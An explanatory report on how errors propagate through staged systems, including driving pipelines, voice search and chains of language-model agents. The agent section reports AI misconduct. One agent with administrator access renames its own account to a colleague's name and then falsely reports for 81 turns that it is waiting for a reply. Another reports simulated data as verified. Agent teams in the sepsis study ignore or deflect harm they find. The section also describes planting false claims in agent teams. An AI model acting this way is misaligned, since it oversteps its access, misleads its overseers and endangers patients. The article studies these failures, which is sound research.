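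A more direct approach is to measure how much an error changes the plan. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced a score of this kind. A planner runs once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and each time it assigns probabilities to where the car will go. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two results, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

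D = Σ p·ln(p/q)

Here p is the probability of an outcome given the true objects, and q is its probability given the detected ones. Suppose the planner stops with probability 0.9 given the true objects, but 0.1 when the detector misses a pedestrian. The divergence is 0.9·ln 9 + 0.1·ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the detector misses a parked car that doesn't affect the plan, the divergence is zero. In the paper's tests, people without special training agreed with this score significantly more often than with standard detection scores.

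But the result depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner, and that developers should test that planner thoroughly first. If a planner fails to account for a hazard, a serious error can look harmless. Uber's software in Tempe did not expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, so misclassifying one there might have been scored as doing little harm.

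Scores for planned paths can have a similar weakness. A common score is the average distance between a model's planned path and the path a human driver took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared this distance with how well recent models drove in a simulator and found a rank correlation of only −0.36, which was not statistically significant. The negative sign is expected, since a smaller distance should go with better driving. A score based on simulating the planned path had a correlation of 0.90 with driving performance across eight models.

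### Replacing one stage's output with the truth

These scores help rank errors, but they do not identify the stage that caused a particular collision. In a simulator, where the true position of every object is known, an engineer can rerun the collision and replace one stage's output with the correct one. If the collision no longer happens, it depended on that stage's error.

The test can give confusing results when two stages are at fault. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when a person steps out 25 metres ahead. Braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 13.8 metres to stop. It covers the other 11.2 metres in 0.8 seconds, so it will hit the person if the total delay before braking is any longer. The detector reports the person late, and the planner then waits before braking. The table shows what happens when both delays last half a second and when both last a full second.

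| Stage corrected | Two delays of 0.5 s | Two delays of 1 s |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Collision | Collision |
| Detector only | Car stops | Collision |
| Planner only | Car stops | Collision |
| Both | Car stops | Car stops |

With half-second delays, correcting either the detector or the planner prevents the collision, so an engineer who tested only one of them would blame that stage. With one-second delays, correcting either stage alone does not prevent the collision, so the same engineer would clear the stage they tested. It is inaccurate to call one stage "the" cause in either case.

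The Cruise car's pull-over was probably like the case with half-second delays, since correcting either the impact location or the map might have prevented it. To find cases like the one with one-second delays, engineers have to correct stages in combination, and a five-stage pipeline has 31 possible combinations.

Engineers also have to decide what counts as a correct output. In the example, a correct planner brakes as soon as the detector reports the person. If the engineers instead made the planner brake the moment the person stepped out, the car would stop however late the detector was. They would then blame the planner for a delay that was partly the detector's. Replacing a later stage's output with the ideal action can hide any number of errors in earlier stages.

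### Searching for failures of a chosen stage

Wang and colleagues ran the noise experiment for MoDitector, a tool that looks for collisions that are easier to trace to one module. An engineer chooses one of four modules (perception, prediction, planning or control), and the tool searches for simulated collisions in which only that module made an error in the last half second before impact.

To find the faulty stage, the tool has to separate a module's own errors from those it inherited. It judges perception by how well the detected boxes overlap the true ones, with more weight on nearby objects. It judges prediction against each object's true path, shifted by perception's error in locating the object, so that this error doesn't count against the predictor. A planner errs if its path runs into the predicted position of a detected object, even if the prediction is wrong. A controller errs if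 the car's movement departs from the plan.

The search begins with a few ordinary traffic scenarios and repeatedly changes the weather and the routes and speeds of other vehicles. Each new version gets a score:

score = (chosen module's error − average error of the other modules) − smallest distance to another object

The tool sums the first part over the final half second. A high score means the chosen module is doing badly, the others are doing well and the car is close to a collision. The tool makes small changes to high-scoring scenarios and larger ones to the rest.

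Wang and colleagues tested MoDitector on Pylot in four situations: joining a motorway, leaving one, and turning left or right at a junction without traffic lights. They compared it with random search and two existing tools that look for collisions of any kind. Each run lasted three hours, and the table gives averages over three repeats. The last column shows how many of MoDitector's collisions disappeared when they replaced the chosen module's output with a correct one.

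| Chosen module | Collisions found by MoDitector | Best result of the other methods | Prevented by the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 55.3 | 18.3 | 89% |
| Prediction | 75.3 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Planning | 71.7 | 34.3 | 100% |
| Control | 14.3 | 7.0 | 100% |

MoDitector found 216.7 qualifying collisions in total, compared with 79 for the best of the other methods. The difference suggests that a general search for collisions covers some modules poorly.

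The results for perception and prediction are good evidence that the tool usually identifies the faulty module. Some collisions remained because later modules made unsafe decisions even with correct input. The 100 per cent result for planning and control is much weaker evidence. Wang and colleagues had no single correct plan to substitute, so they used immediate braking, which can prevent a collision whichever module was at fault.

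Collisions in which only one module is faulty also seem to be a minority. In a preliminary study, the two existing tools produced 363 collisions, and 237 of them (65 per cent) did not meet the test for any one module, typically because several had made errors. The way the tool measures perception may explain part of this. As published, the formula gives a perfectly detected object an error that grows with its distance, and a single object beyond half the detection range would count as a perception error.

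The half-second window is another limitation. In Tempe, the damaging errors came more than a second before impact. MoDitector's measure of perception also ignores an object's class. MoDitector would probably have found nothing wrong with perception or prediction in that crash. A longer window would include the earlier errors but also more errors in other modules, so fewer collisions would qualify.

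## Would training all the stages together remove the problem?

In a pipeline of learned models, even a correct fix to one stage can make the whole system worse, because later stages have adapted to the old fault. Training all the stages together avoids this mismatch, but it does not prevent all errors and can make the remaining ones harder to find.

### A fix that causes a collision

Suppose a distance estimator reports every pedestrian as 2 metres nearer than they are. A second team trains the next model, which decides when to brake, on these reports and on recordings of careful drivers who began braking 15 metres away. The training data doesn't label the bias, but the braking model learns in effect to add 2 metres because that fits the recordings best. At 50 km/h, braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 13.8 metres to stop.

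The first team then discovers the bias and removes it.

| | Reported distance when braking starts | Distance after the learned correction | True distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 13 m | 15 m | 15 m | Stops 1.2 m short |
| After the fix | 13 m | 15 m | 13 m | Hits the person at about 12 km/h |
| After retraining the braking model | 15 m | 15 m | 15 m | Stops 1.2 m short |

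The estimator is more accurate after the fix, and nobody has touched the braking model, yet the car now hits the pedestrian.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google warn about this situation, in which a model has fitted itself to a miscalibrated input and someone silently corrects the input. They call the wider problem entanglement, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A learned model mixes its inputs, so a change in one can alter how much weight the model should give to all the others. Changes to training settings and thresholds can have similar effects.

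Retraining solves the problem in the example only if the first team knows that the braking model exists. Sculley and colleagues point out that engineers often take a convenient output from a log or shared file without telling the team that produces it. One precaution is to keep a frozen copy of the old output until every known user has tested the new one. The frozen copy may go out of date, and someone has to maintain both versions.

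Sometimes engineers create this dependence on purpose. If a pedestrian detector works poorly in snow, a team may leave it unchanged and add a small model that corrects its output. Another team may then add a correction for snow at night. Sculley and colleagues call such a stack a correction cascade. Each addition is quick to build, but it learns to correct the particular mistakes of the models beneath it, so improving any one of those models can make the final output worse. Sculley and colleagues recommend training the original model to distinguish these cases, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model.

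### When retraining is not enough

In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) define a self-defeating improvement as a change that makes a model better on its own test but makes at least one downstream model worse, even after retraining.

One example is a system that detects cars and pedestrians with a pair of cameras. Its first model estimates disparity, the number of pixels by which a point shifts between the left and right images. The point's distance is C/disparity, where C depends on the cameras. If C is 400, a point 10 metres away shifts by 40 pixels and one 40 metres away shifts by 10 pixels. An estimate that is one pixel too low puts the near point at 10.3 metres and the far one at 44.4 metres.

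Wu and colleagues trained one version of this model to minimise errors in distance, which made it concentrate on far points. They trained another to minimise errors in pixels, which is also how they tested both versions. The second version's average error was 1.21 pixels, compared with 1.28 for the first. They then trained two kinds of detector on each version's output. The table shows the detectors' average precision, with results from perfect distances for comparison.

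| Detector | First version | Improved version | Perfect distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.9 | 38.8 | 68.1 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.6 | 32.8 | 55.5 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.4 | 27.6 | 55.2 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.0 | 43.1 | 62.2 |

The improved version was more accurate within 20 metres, but its error on more distant points rose from about 1.1 to about 1.2 pixels. Most of the cars were relatively far away, so the average error improved because of gains at the distances that mattered least for detecting cars. Car detection scores dropped by only about one point, but they dropped with both detectors.

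The pedestrian result needs a different explanation, because that test counted only people within 20 metres, where the new distances were better. Point-RCNN had trained on pedestrians at all distances, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the noisier data for distant pedestrians made it harder to learn what a person looks like. When they trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the improved distances raised its score from 30.5 to 34.2.

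Perfect distances would have helped every detector a great deal, so it is still worth improving early stages.

Retraining a later stage cannot help if an improvement to an earlier stage removes information that the later stage needs. Suppose a camera detector misses 10 pedestrians in 100 and a lidar detector misses 8 others. A planner that stops if either detector reports someone misses nobody. Engineers then replace the camera detector with one that misses only 6, all of whom the lidar detector also misses. The camera detector has improved, but the system now misses 6 people, and the detectors' outputs contain no information that would let the planner learn to find them.

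### The case for training the stages together

In end-to-end training, developers measure the error in the final output, such as the car's planned path. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how a small change to each parameter, all the way back to the sensors, would affect that error. The distance estimator and the braking model would therefore adjust to each other. In the two-camera system, training would put more weight on the distances that matter for detection.

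The stages also no longer need a hand-designed interface. They can exchange embeddings, long lists of numbers whose meaning the model learns in training. *Li-ViP3D++* (Halinkovic, Masarykova and colleagues, 2026) points out that turn indicators, brake lights and body posture can then inform predictions, whereas a conventional interface might pass on only a position and a speed. Exchanging embeddings reduces the information loss described earlier, although a model can still learn to ignore something important.

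The idea of training all the stages together is old. In 1989, a small neural network called ALVINN steered a vehicle directly from camera and laser data, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026). The idea has recently revived, largely because driving rules are hard to write by hand. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, gives the example of deciding whether to drive around a puddle, according to Briefly's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*.

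Halinkovic and colleagues compared a conventional pipeline with several jointly trained models that detect road users and predict their paths. The accuracy score in the table rises with correct predictions and falls with false objects. The last column shows the distance between the true position after six seconds and the end of the best of six predicted paths.

| System | Training | Accuracy | Final position error |
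|---|---|---|---|
| Detector and conventional tracker | Separate | 0.191 | 3.10 m |
| ViP3D (cameras) | Joint | 0.236 | 2.35 m |
| Li-ViP3D (cameras and lidar) | Joint | 0.250 | 2.20 m |
| Li-ViP3D++ (cameras and lidar, new fusion method) | Joint | 0.505 | 1.80 m |

Joint training does better in the first two rows, but the comparison is not entirely fair. Halinkovic and colleagues retrained ViP3D, which lowered its final position error from a published 2.90 metres to 2.35. They mention no similar retraining of the conventional pipeline, so better training may account for much of the difference. Between the last two models, both of which train their stages jointly, a better way of combining camera and lidar data roughly doubled the accuracy score. That gain was much larger than the one from switching from separate to joint training.

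### Harder diagnosis and rare events

Tesla used to build explicit modules because that approach was, in Elluswamy's words, "so much easier to debug", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. A network that turns images directly into steering has no object list that engineers can check, or replace with a correct one when they rerun a collision. If Uber's car in Tempe had used such a network, investigators might have had only sensor data and driving commands, with no record of the system's changing classifications of the pedestrian.

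Engineers at Motional, a self-driving car company, and researchers at MIT have proposed one method for making such networks easier to interpret, the Concept-Wrapper Network. An explanation produced after the fact is useful for diagnosis, but an explanation can help stop an error only if it is reliable and arrives before the car acts.

End-to-end training also needs a lot of data. Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a simple model on between 16 and 8,192 hours of driving. The model takes camera images, the car's motion and a navigation instruction, and produces a path for the next three seconds. With one camera, doubling the data from 4,096 to 8,192 hours reduced the average error at the end of the path by about 2.6 per cent, from 0.936 to 0.912 metres.

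They fitted this curve to the results:

error = 0.543 + 1.358·h^(−0.396)

where h is the number of hours and the error is scaled so that the largest value is 1. The first term is a floor that more data cannot lower. At 8,192 hours, the curve gives about 0.581, so even unlimited data would reduce the error by less than 7 per cent. Naumann and colleagues estimate that a 1 per cent improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3 per cent about 29,000 and 5 per cent about 273,000. Their earlier forecasts had mostly been too optimistic.

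This limit is partly due to the model's size. A larger version reached the same accuracy with about 3,000 hours of data, so the curve does not apply to end-to-end driving in general.

Less common manoeuvres were harder. Lane changes made up 3 per cent of the data, and after 8,192 hours their final error was 1.54 metres, compared with 0.88 metres for staying in lane. The lane-change error also fell more slowly as data increased. Someone pushing a bicycle across a dark road is much rarer than a lane change. A separate detector can learn from any labelled picture of such a person, but a model that only imitates driving needs recordings in which a driver responded correctly.

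Better predictions on recorded data did not always lead to better driving. Naumann and colleagues let their models drive on two simulated motorway routes with little traffic and measured the average distance before the car left the road. This distance grew as training data increased to 256 hours, then levelled off at about 1 kilometre. Adjusting the images to resemble the simulator's more closely and enlarging the part of the model that plans the path both failed to help.

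The feedback described earlier is part of the explanation, and joint training does not remove it. The model still needs examples of recovering from errors, as in DAgger, or training in which it drives. The test covered only two routes and a model with no memory of earlier images, so the 1-kilometre limit is weak evidence about commercial systems.

### What driving developers use now

Many recent designs train the stages jointly but still produce outputs that people and other software can read. Li-ViP3D++, for example, outputs objects and tracks as well as predicted paths. Waymo's robotaxis use a similar compromise on public roads.

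Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with two components that process sensor data. One combines camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions. The other, a vision-language model, uses general knowledge to interpret images of unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a third component that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car.

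Training signals pass through the whole of Waymo's model, and its components exchange embeddings. The model also outputs explicit objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout, which Waymo uses for checks, simulation and evaluation. A separate layer in the car then checks the planned path.

These readable outputs restore some of what a pure end-to-end system loses, but a correct object list does not prove that the path was based on it, because the path generator also receives embeddings. And if the sensor component misses a pedestrian, both the object list and the embeddings may omit her.

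Tesla has gone further towards a single network. In 2024 it replaced hand-written driving rules with an end-to-end network for city driving, and at the end of September it did the same for motorways, according to Fortune (2025). In a post reported by Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, Elluswamy contrasts this network with rivals' separate modules for perception, planning and control. Wayve, a British developer, also trains one model for the whole driving task.

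Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) argued against both a large collection of specialised models, which the company had found impossible to maintain, and a pure end-to-end system, which it considers too hard to understand. Waymo had instead moved to fewer, larger models. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety standard at the scale it operates.

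Waymo has experience that its competitors lack, but neither of its posts reports results comparing the two designs. Axios observes that the standards Waymo favours would also protect its lead. Waymo reports that its cars have had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That record reflects the whole service, including its sensors, maps and testing, so it cannot show how much the model's design contributed.

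### Speech as a second test

Speech allows a more direct comparison, because researchers can give the same model either a recording or a transcript. In traditional voice search, one system transcribed the query and another searched for the text. *Speech-to-Retrieval (S2R)* (Variani and Riley, 2025) gives the example of someone asking for "The Scream" painting. If the first system transcribes "scream" as "screen", the second looks for pages about screen painting and usually can't recover the original word.

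To measure how much such mistakes worsened the search results, Variani and Riley replaced the automatic transcripts with ones made by people. They scored the results by mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 point if the first correct result is at the top of the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, and averages these scores over all queries. The human transcripts gave clearly better results in every language tested.

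Google's replacement, Speech-to-Retrieval, skips the transcript. One network turns the recording into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each document. The two networks are trained together on pairs of spoken queries and relevant documents, so that matching pairs get similar numbers. The system clearly outperformed the chain and came close to the results the chain achieved with perfect transcripts. By October 2025, Google was using it for voice search in several languages.

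Variani and Riley also found that fewer transcription errors did not reliably mean better search results. *Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) suggests this is because transcribers are usually trained to get every word right, while search depends mostly on a few informative words. Mishearing "scream" therefore harms the results in a way that mishearing "the" does not. Wu and colleagues' distance model had much the same problem, since its test score counted errors that mattered little to the next stage.

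Other recent comparisons are less one-sided. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a Google model that searches by comparing such lists of numbers. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (Allauzen, Bagby and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose language models. The search scores below are mean reciprocal ranks, counting only the top ten results. The question-answering score measures how well answers match the correct ones.

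| Task | Model | From the recording | From an automatic transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search in the same language | Gemini Embedding 2 | 0.756 | 0.736 |
| Search across languages | Gemini Embedding 2 | 0.726 | 0.676 |
| Search in the same language | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.697 | 0.662 |
| Search across languages | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.536 | 0.567 |
| Search in the same language | GPT-4o mini | 0.609 | 0.608 |
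| Search across languages | GPT-4o mini | 0.587 | 0.587 |
| Question answering | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.558 | 0.587 |

Allauzen and colleagues conclude that the two approaches are "equally viable". Some of their search averages appear to omit some languages, so small differences between the two columns mean little.

The search test also limited how much a direct model could gain, because the language models only reordered candidates that an earlier search had found using a transcript. If a transcription error kept the right passage off that list, a model given the original recording could not add it. In same-language search, the right passage was among the earlier search's top ten results 80 per cent of the time with transcripts from Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, compared with 94 per cent with perfect transcripts. Gemini Embedding 2 searched directly from the recording, which may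 explain its more consistent advantage.

The candidate list cannot explain the question-answering result, because the model received the relevant passage along with the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better with Whisper's transcript than with the recording, perhaps because it handled text better than audio. The newer Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.588 from recordings and 0.589 from perfect transcripts, so the weakness with audio had almost disappeared.

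With a transcript, a user who sees "screen painting" on the display can also correct it before searching again. Developers can keep the transcript without treating transcription as a separate problem. Allauzen and colleagues recommend optimising the speech and language components together in either design. In a chain, this could mean training the transcriber to preserve the words that matter most for search, even if it makes more mistakes on the others.

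## Do chains of language-model agents fail in the same way?

Every interface in a chain of language-model agents carries text, like the single interface in a voice search that uses a transcript. An agent is a language model that can act, for example by searching a database or sending an email. Several agents can share a job: one reads the request, another plans, others use tools, and a last one reports the result. If each agent receives only the previous agent's message, an early error spreads much as it does in a car. The error does less damage if later agents also have the original request.

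### One misread request

A customer has two open orders with a shop, the first for two lamps and the second for a desk. The customer writes, "I ordered two lamps. Please cancel the second one if it hasn't shipped." The table shows how four agents might mishandle this invented request.

| Agent | What it passes on |
|---|---|
| Reader | Cancel the customer's second order if it has not shipped |
| Planner | Find the second order, check its status, cancel it, refund it |
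| Tool user | Second order: one desk, not shipped; cancelled and refunded |
| Reporter | "We have cancelled your second order and refunded you" |

Only the reader made a mistake. The others followed their instructions, and even the final message is true. The order record listed a desk, which does not fit a request about lamps, but the agent that opened the record never saw the request.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a real run with a similar pattern by a single agent working through many steps. In a simulated software company, the agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and, for the remaining 81 turns, reported that it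 was still waiting for Alex's reply.

In both examples, as in a sensing pipeline, later steps build on earlier output. The clearest difference is time. A car may have under two seconds to correct an error, while an agent can usually stop and ask which item the customer meant. The agent can also reread the request and notice that it has confused a desk with a lamp, whereas a planner that receives only a class code can't check it against the original sensor data.

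Other differences make agent chains harder to protect. Free text has no fixed list of valid values, so a format check has little to test. A language model can fill a gap with invented detail, which makes a mistake look better supported. Agents can also change systems outside the chain. In the simulated company, resetting the agent's memory would not have restored the account's name.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, included cascading failures in its December 2025 list for agent systems. The draft entry, Henderson and Nagpal's *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, defines them as cases where a single error spreads from one agent to another, "leading to compound failures and system-wide harm". The error can be an invented fact, a malicious input, a corrupted tool or a tampered memory. The final wording, as quoted in Fainstein's *OWASP ASI08 Says Your Multi-Agent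 System Needs Cascade Detection*, is almost the same. The entry defines a category of risk but does not indicate how often such failures happen.

### What later agents can see

In *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested how much it helps agents to see the original request. They built a chain of four agents to solve maths word problems. The first extracted the facts, the second set up the calculation, the third computed it and the fourth formatted the answer. They planted a false step and a wrong answer in the first agent's output. In one version, each later agent saw only the previous agent's message, and in another it also saw the original problem. The table shows how many of 120 problems each version solved.

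| Model | No planted error, message only | Planted error, message only | Planted error, message and problem | One model working alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 68 | 25 | 72 | 100 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83 | 24 | 69 | 98 |
| Phi-4 | 100 | 23 | 70 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 16 | 44 | 62 |

With the first three models, the planted error ruined more than half of the answers that the chain would otherwise have got right. Showing the agents the problem again recovered most of that loss by lowering p, the chance in the earlier error formula that a stage errs on bad input. Most of the benefit came from the first agent after the error. When only that agent saw the problem, the Qwen3-14B chain's correct answers rose from 25 to 64.

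When Bu and colleagues replaced every word of the problem with a blank, accuracy dropped again, so the extra text did not help merely by making the prompt longer. Passing on all the earlier messages was no substitute for the problem either, because those messages contain the error.

The repair was incomplete, though. When every agent could see the problem, the first three models solved between 97 and 104 problems without a planted error and about 30 fewer with one. Phi-4 gave 25 more correct answers when the faulty message was replaced with an uninformative line, even though the agents could see the problem in both cases. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites a similar finding from 10,000 agent runs, in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than having no plan.

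These are small models, and Bu and colleagues turned off their step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models may recover better. The chain also did worse than a single model on three of the four rows before anyone planted an error. Splitting up a short maths problem creates more chances for error and brings little benefit.

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found in *Hallucination Cascade* that errors can shrink along a chain. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as vaccines and the Roman Empire, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B. Every agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported statements, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last.

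Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents were not simply correcting mistakes. The score counts a statement as unsupported if it matches nothing in a list of reference facts. An agent could therefore improve the score by deleting true statements that are not on the list.

Stronger models can also make errors harder to see. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested models on long series of edits to the same document. Weaker models mostly lost content, while the most advanced ones mostly altered it. A reader may notice a missing paragraph but is less likely to notice a changed figure in a fluent one. The stronger models were no better at avoiding small errors, but they went longer before making a serious one.

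### How a false claim spreads through a team

Many agent systems are networks in which agents read one another's messages over several rounds. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted one false claim in teams of agents built with six common software frameworks. The claim was an outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six teams, every agent ended up repeating the claim or relying on it. Some of these teams included an agent whose job was to review the others' work.

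Xie and colleagues model this like the spread of an infection. If an agent adopts the claim with probability β after reading one message that contains it, the probability after reading k such messages is

1 − (1 − β)^k

For teams in which everyone reads everyone else's messages, they estimated β at 0.37. An agent that reads the claim once therefore has a 37 per cent chance of adopting it, and one that reads it from four other agents has an 84 per cent chance. If the four messages all come from the same source, they are no better as evidence than one, as with driving modules that share one input.

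How far an error spreads depends heavily on where it starts. In two frameworks, a supervisor exchanges messages with a group of workers. A false claim planted in the supervisor reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached only 10 per cent of agents in one framework and 16 per cent in the other. The agent that reads the customer's request is in a similar position to the supervisor, because all the other agents depend on its output.

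The 100 per cent figures probably overstate how easily an ordinary mistake spreads, because the claim was in the first agent's instructions, and developers train models to follow instructions. When Xie and colleagues inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final result. The highest rate was 47 per cent, in one framework on one type of task.

### Does a coordinator contain errors?

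Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on six sets of tasks such as financial analysis and software repair, and gave each arrangement the same computing budget. The last column of the table is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, calculated from the average success rates.

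| Arrangement | Success rate | Error amplification | Relative failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents, combined at the end | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Coordinator, with some direct messages | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |
| Coordinator only | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |

The 17.2 for independent agents is a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the text of the runs. It is not the ratio of failure rates, which they put at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The averages in the table give slightly lower ratios. In their statistical model, error amplification had no significant effect on success by itself.

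The independent agents never read one another's messages, and the system simply joined their answers together, so they were not a chain either. Their poor results are evidence that unchecked mistakes survive, but not that mistakes grow as one agent passes them to the next.

The coordinator did reduce some kinds of error. Single agents left out information they needed in 16 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the task, compared with 8 per cent for teams with a coordinator. But the kind of task mattered more to overall success. On financial analysis, where agents can study separate documents in parallel, a coordinator raised success from 35 to 63 per cent. The closest of the six tasks to a pipeline was a planning game in which each step depends on the one before, and there a coordinator lowered success from 57 to 28 per cent.

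### Where failed runs first go wrong

Researchers have also traced the causes of failures that were not deliberately introduced. *Aegis* (2025) marked the first failed subtask in each of 142 failed runs, leaving out mistakes that the agent corrected. Wang and colleagues looked instead for the earliest error whose effects reached the final result. They studied 95 failed runs, nearly all from Who&When, a 2025 collection in which teams of agents answered questions by searching the web and writing code.

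The error typically occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 42 per cent of runs, the error was a wrong decision despite adequate information, and in 26 per cent it was made-up information, such as results from a search that never took place. In ten runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or different task, so the agents that answered never received the original question.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, for example, noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. *PIVOT* (2026) likewise found that agents failed more often by ignoring information than by lacking it.

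Agents responded to the error in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed it. A new plan often changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form. Access to the source therefore gives agents a chance to repair the error, but they often fail to use it.

These figures come only from failed runs, so, like the crash reports, they cannot be used to estimate what share of errors get corrected. A language model annotated the runs, and no human checked its annotations. In 59 per cent of the runs that also had a human label, the model's choice of the first error was within one step of that label. However, the human annotators were looking for the decisive mistake, which can come after the first error.

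Finding the first error is generally difficult. *ReCast* (2026) had three leading models each choose the step that caused the failure in 1,496 runs. All three agreed on 766 runs, and 384 needed manual review. People can agree closely when the definition is strict. *AgentRx* (2026) had annotators mark the first failure that a run never recovered from, and their agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

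Sometimes no agent is to blame for a failure. In 26 of the 58 longer runs in Who&When, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The labels in Who&When attribute the failure in 21 of them to an agent other than the coordinator, most often the web-browsing agent.

### Problems that nobody owns

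A team can also fail without passing on any false information. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked both single agents and teams of one manager and eight programmers to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

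The two goals were incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each costs $1,445 per patient on average. The agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice, and teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two.

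Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program and to discover that it missed patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it, and often ignored the problem, explained it away or treated it as another agent's responsibility. Each programmer could complete its own module as instructed while the whole program sent sick patients home. Dulac and colleagues describe this kind of failure, in which parts work as specified but interact unsafely.

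The next table shows how much several changes raised the share of cases caught, after adjusting for differences between models. The last column shows how much of the gain remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Change from the ordinary team | Gain (percentage points) | Gain not explained by testing, finding and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 3.9 |
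| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

One of the programmers served as safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. This made testing and repair more likely. The document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have helped by making the agents more cautious in their own modules. The gain from a group chat was not statistically significant, and having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

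The statistical adjustment cannot prove that neglected testing caused the gap, because Srinivasan and colleagues did not control which teams tested their programs. They assigned the safety leads, though, and the improvement in teams that had one supports the same explanation. The explanation was weaker for a second task, a news recommender that had to balance popularity against misinformation. A safety lead alone helped inconsistently there, and adding the document made the benefit more reliable.

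The size of the gap also changed between tasks. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on sepsis but the smallest on news, where its gap was 3 points and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Tests of a single agent, or of a team on one task, are therefore a poor guide to how a team using the same model will behave on a different task.

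## How can checks between stages stop an error?

Agents in failed chains often had evidence against the first error but rarely acted on it. Engineers can put a check between two stages so that an output must be compared with other evidence, and pass, before the next stage acts.

### Validating inputs

The simplest check compares incoming data with a schema, a written description of valid data. For an object list, a schema might allow class codes from 0 to 11, probabilities from 0 to 1 and speeds up to 70 metres per second. For a data file, it might also specify the columns and the maximum number of rows. A row limit would have stopped Cloudflare's oversized feature file.

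Google validates petabytes of production data a day, according to Colyer in *Putting Machine Learning into Production Systems*. It does this because errors in the input can cancel out any gain from better training, as Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019) explain in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) describes how TensorFlow Data Validation, an open-source library, validates data. The library builds a schema, including summary statistics, from earlier data sets, and a person approves it. When a new batch violates the schema, a person decides whether to repair the data or update the schema.

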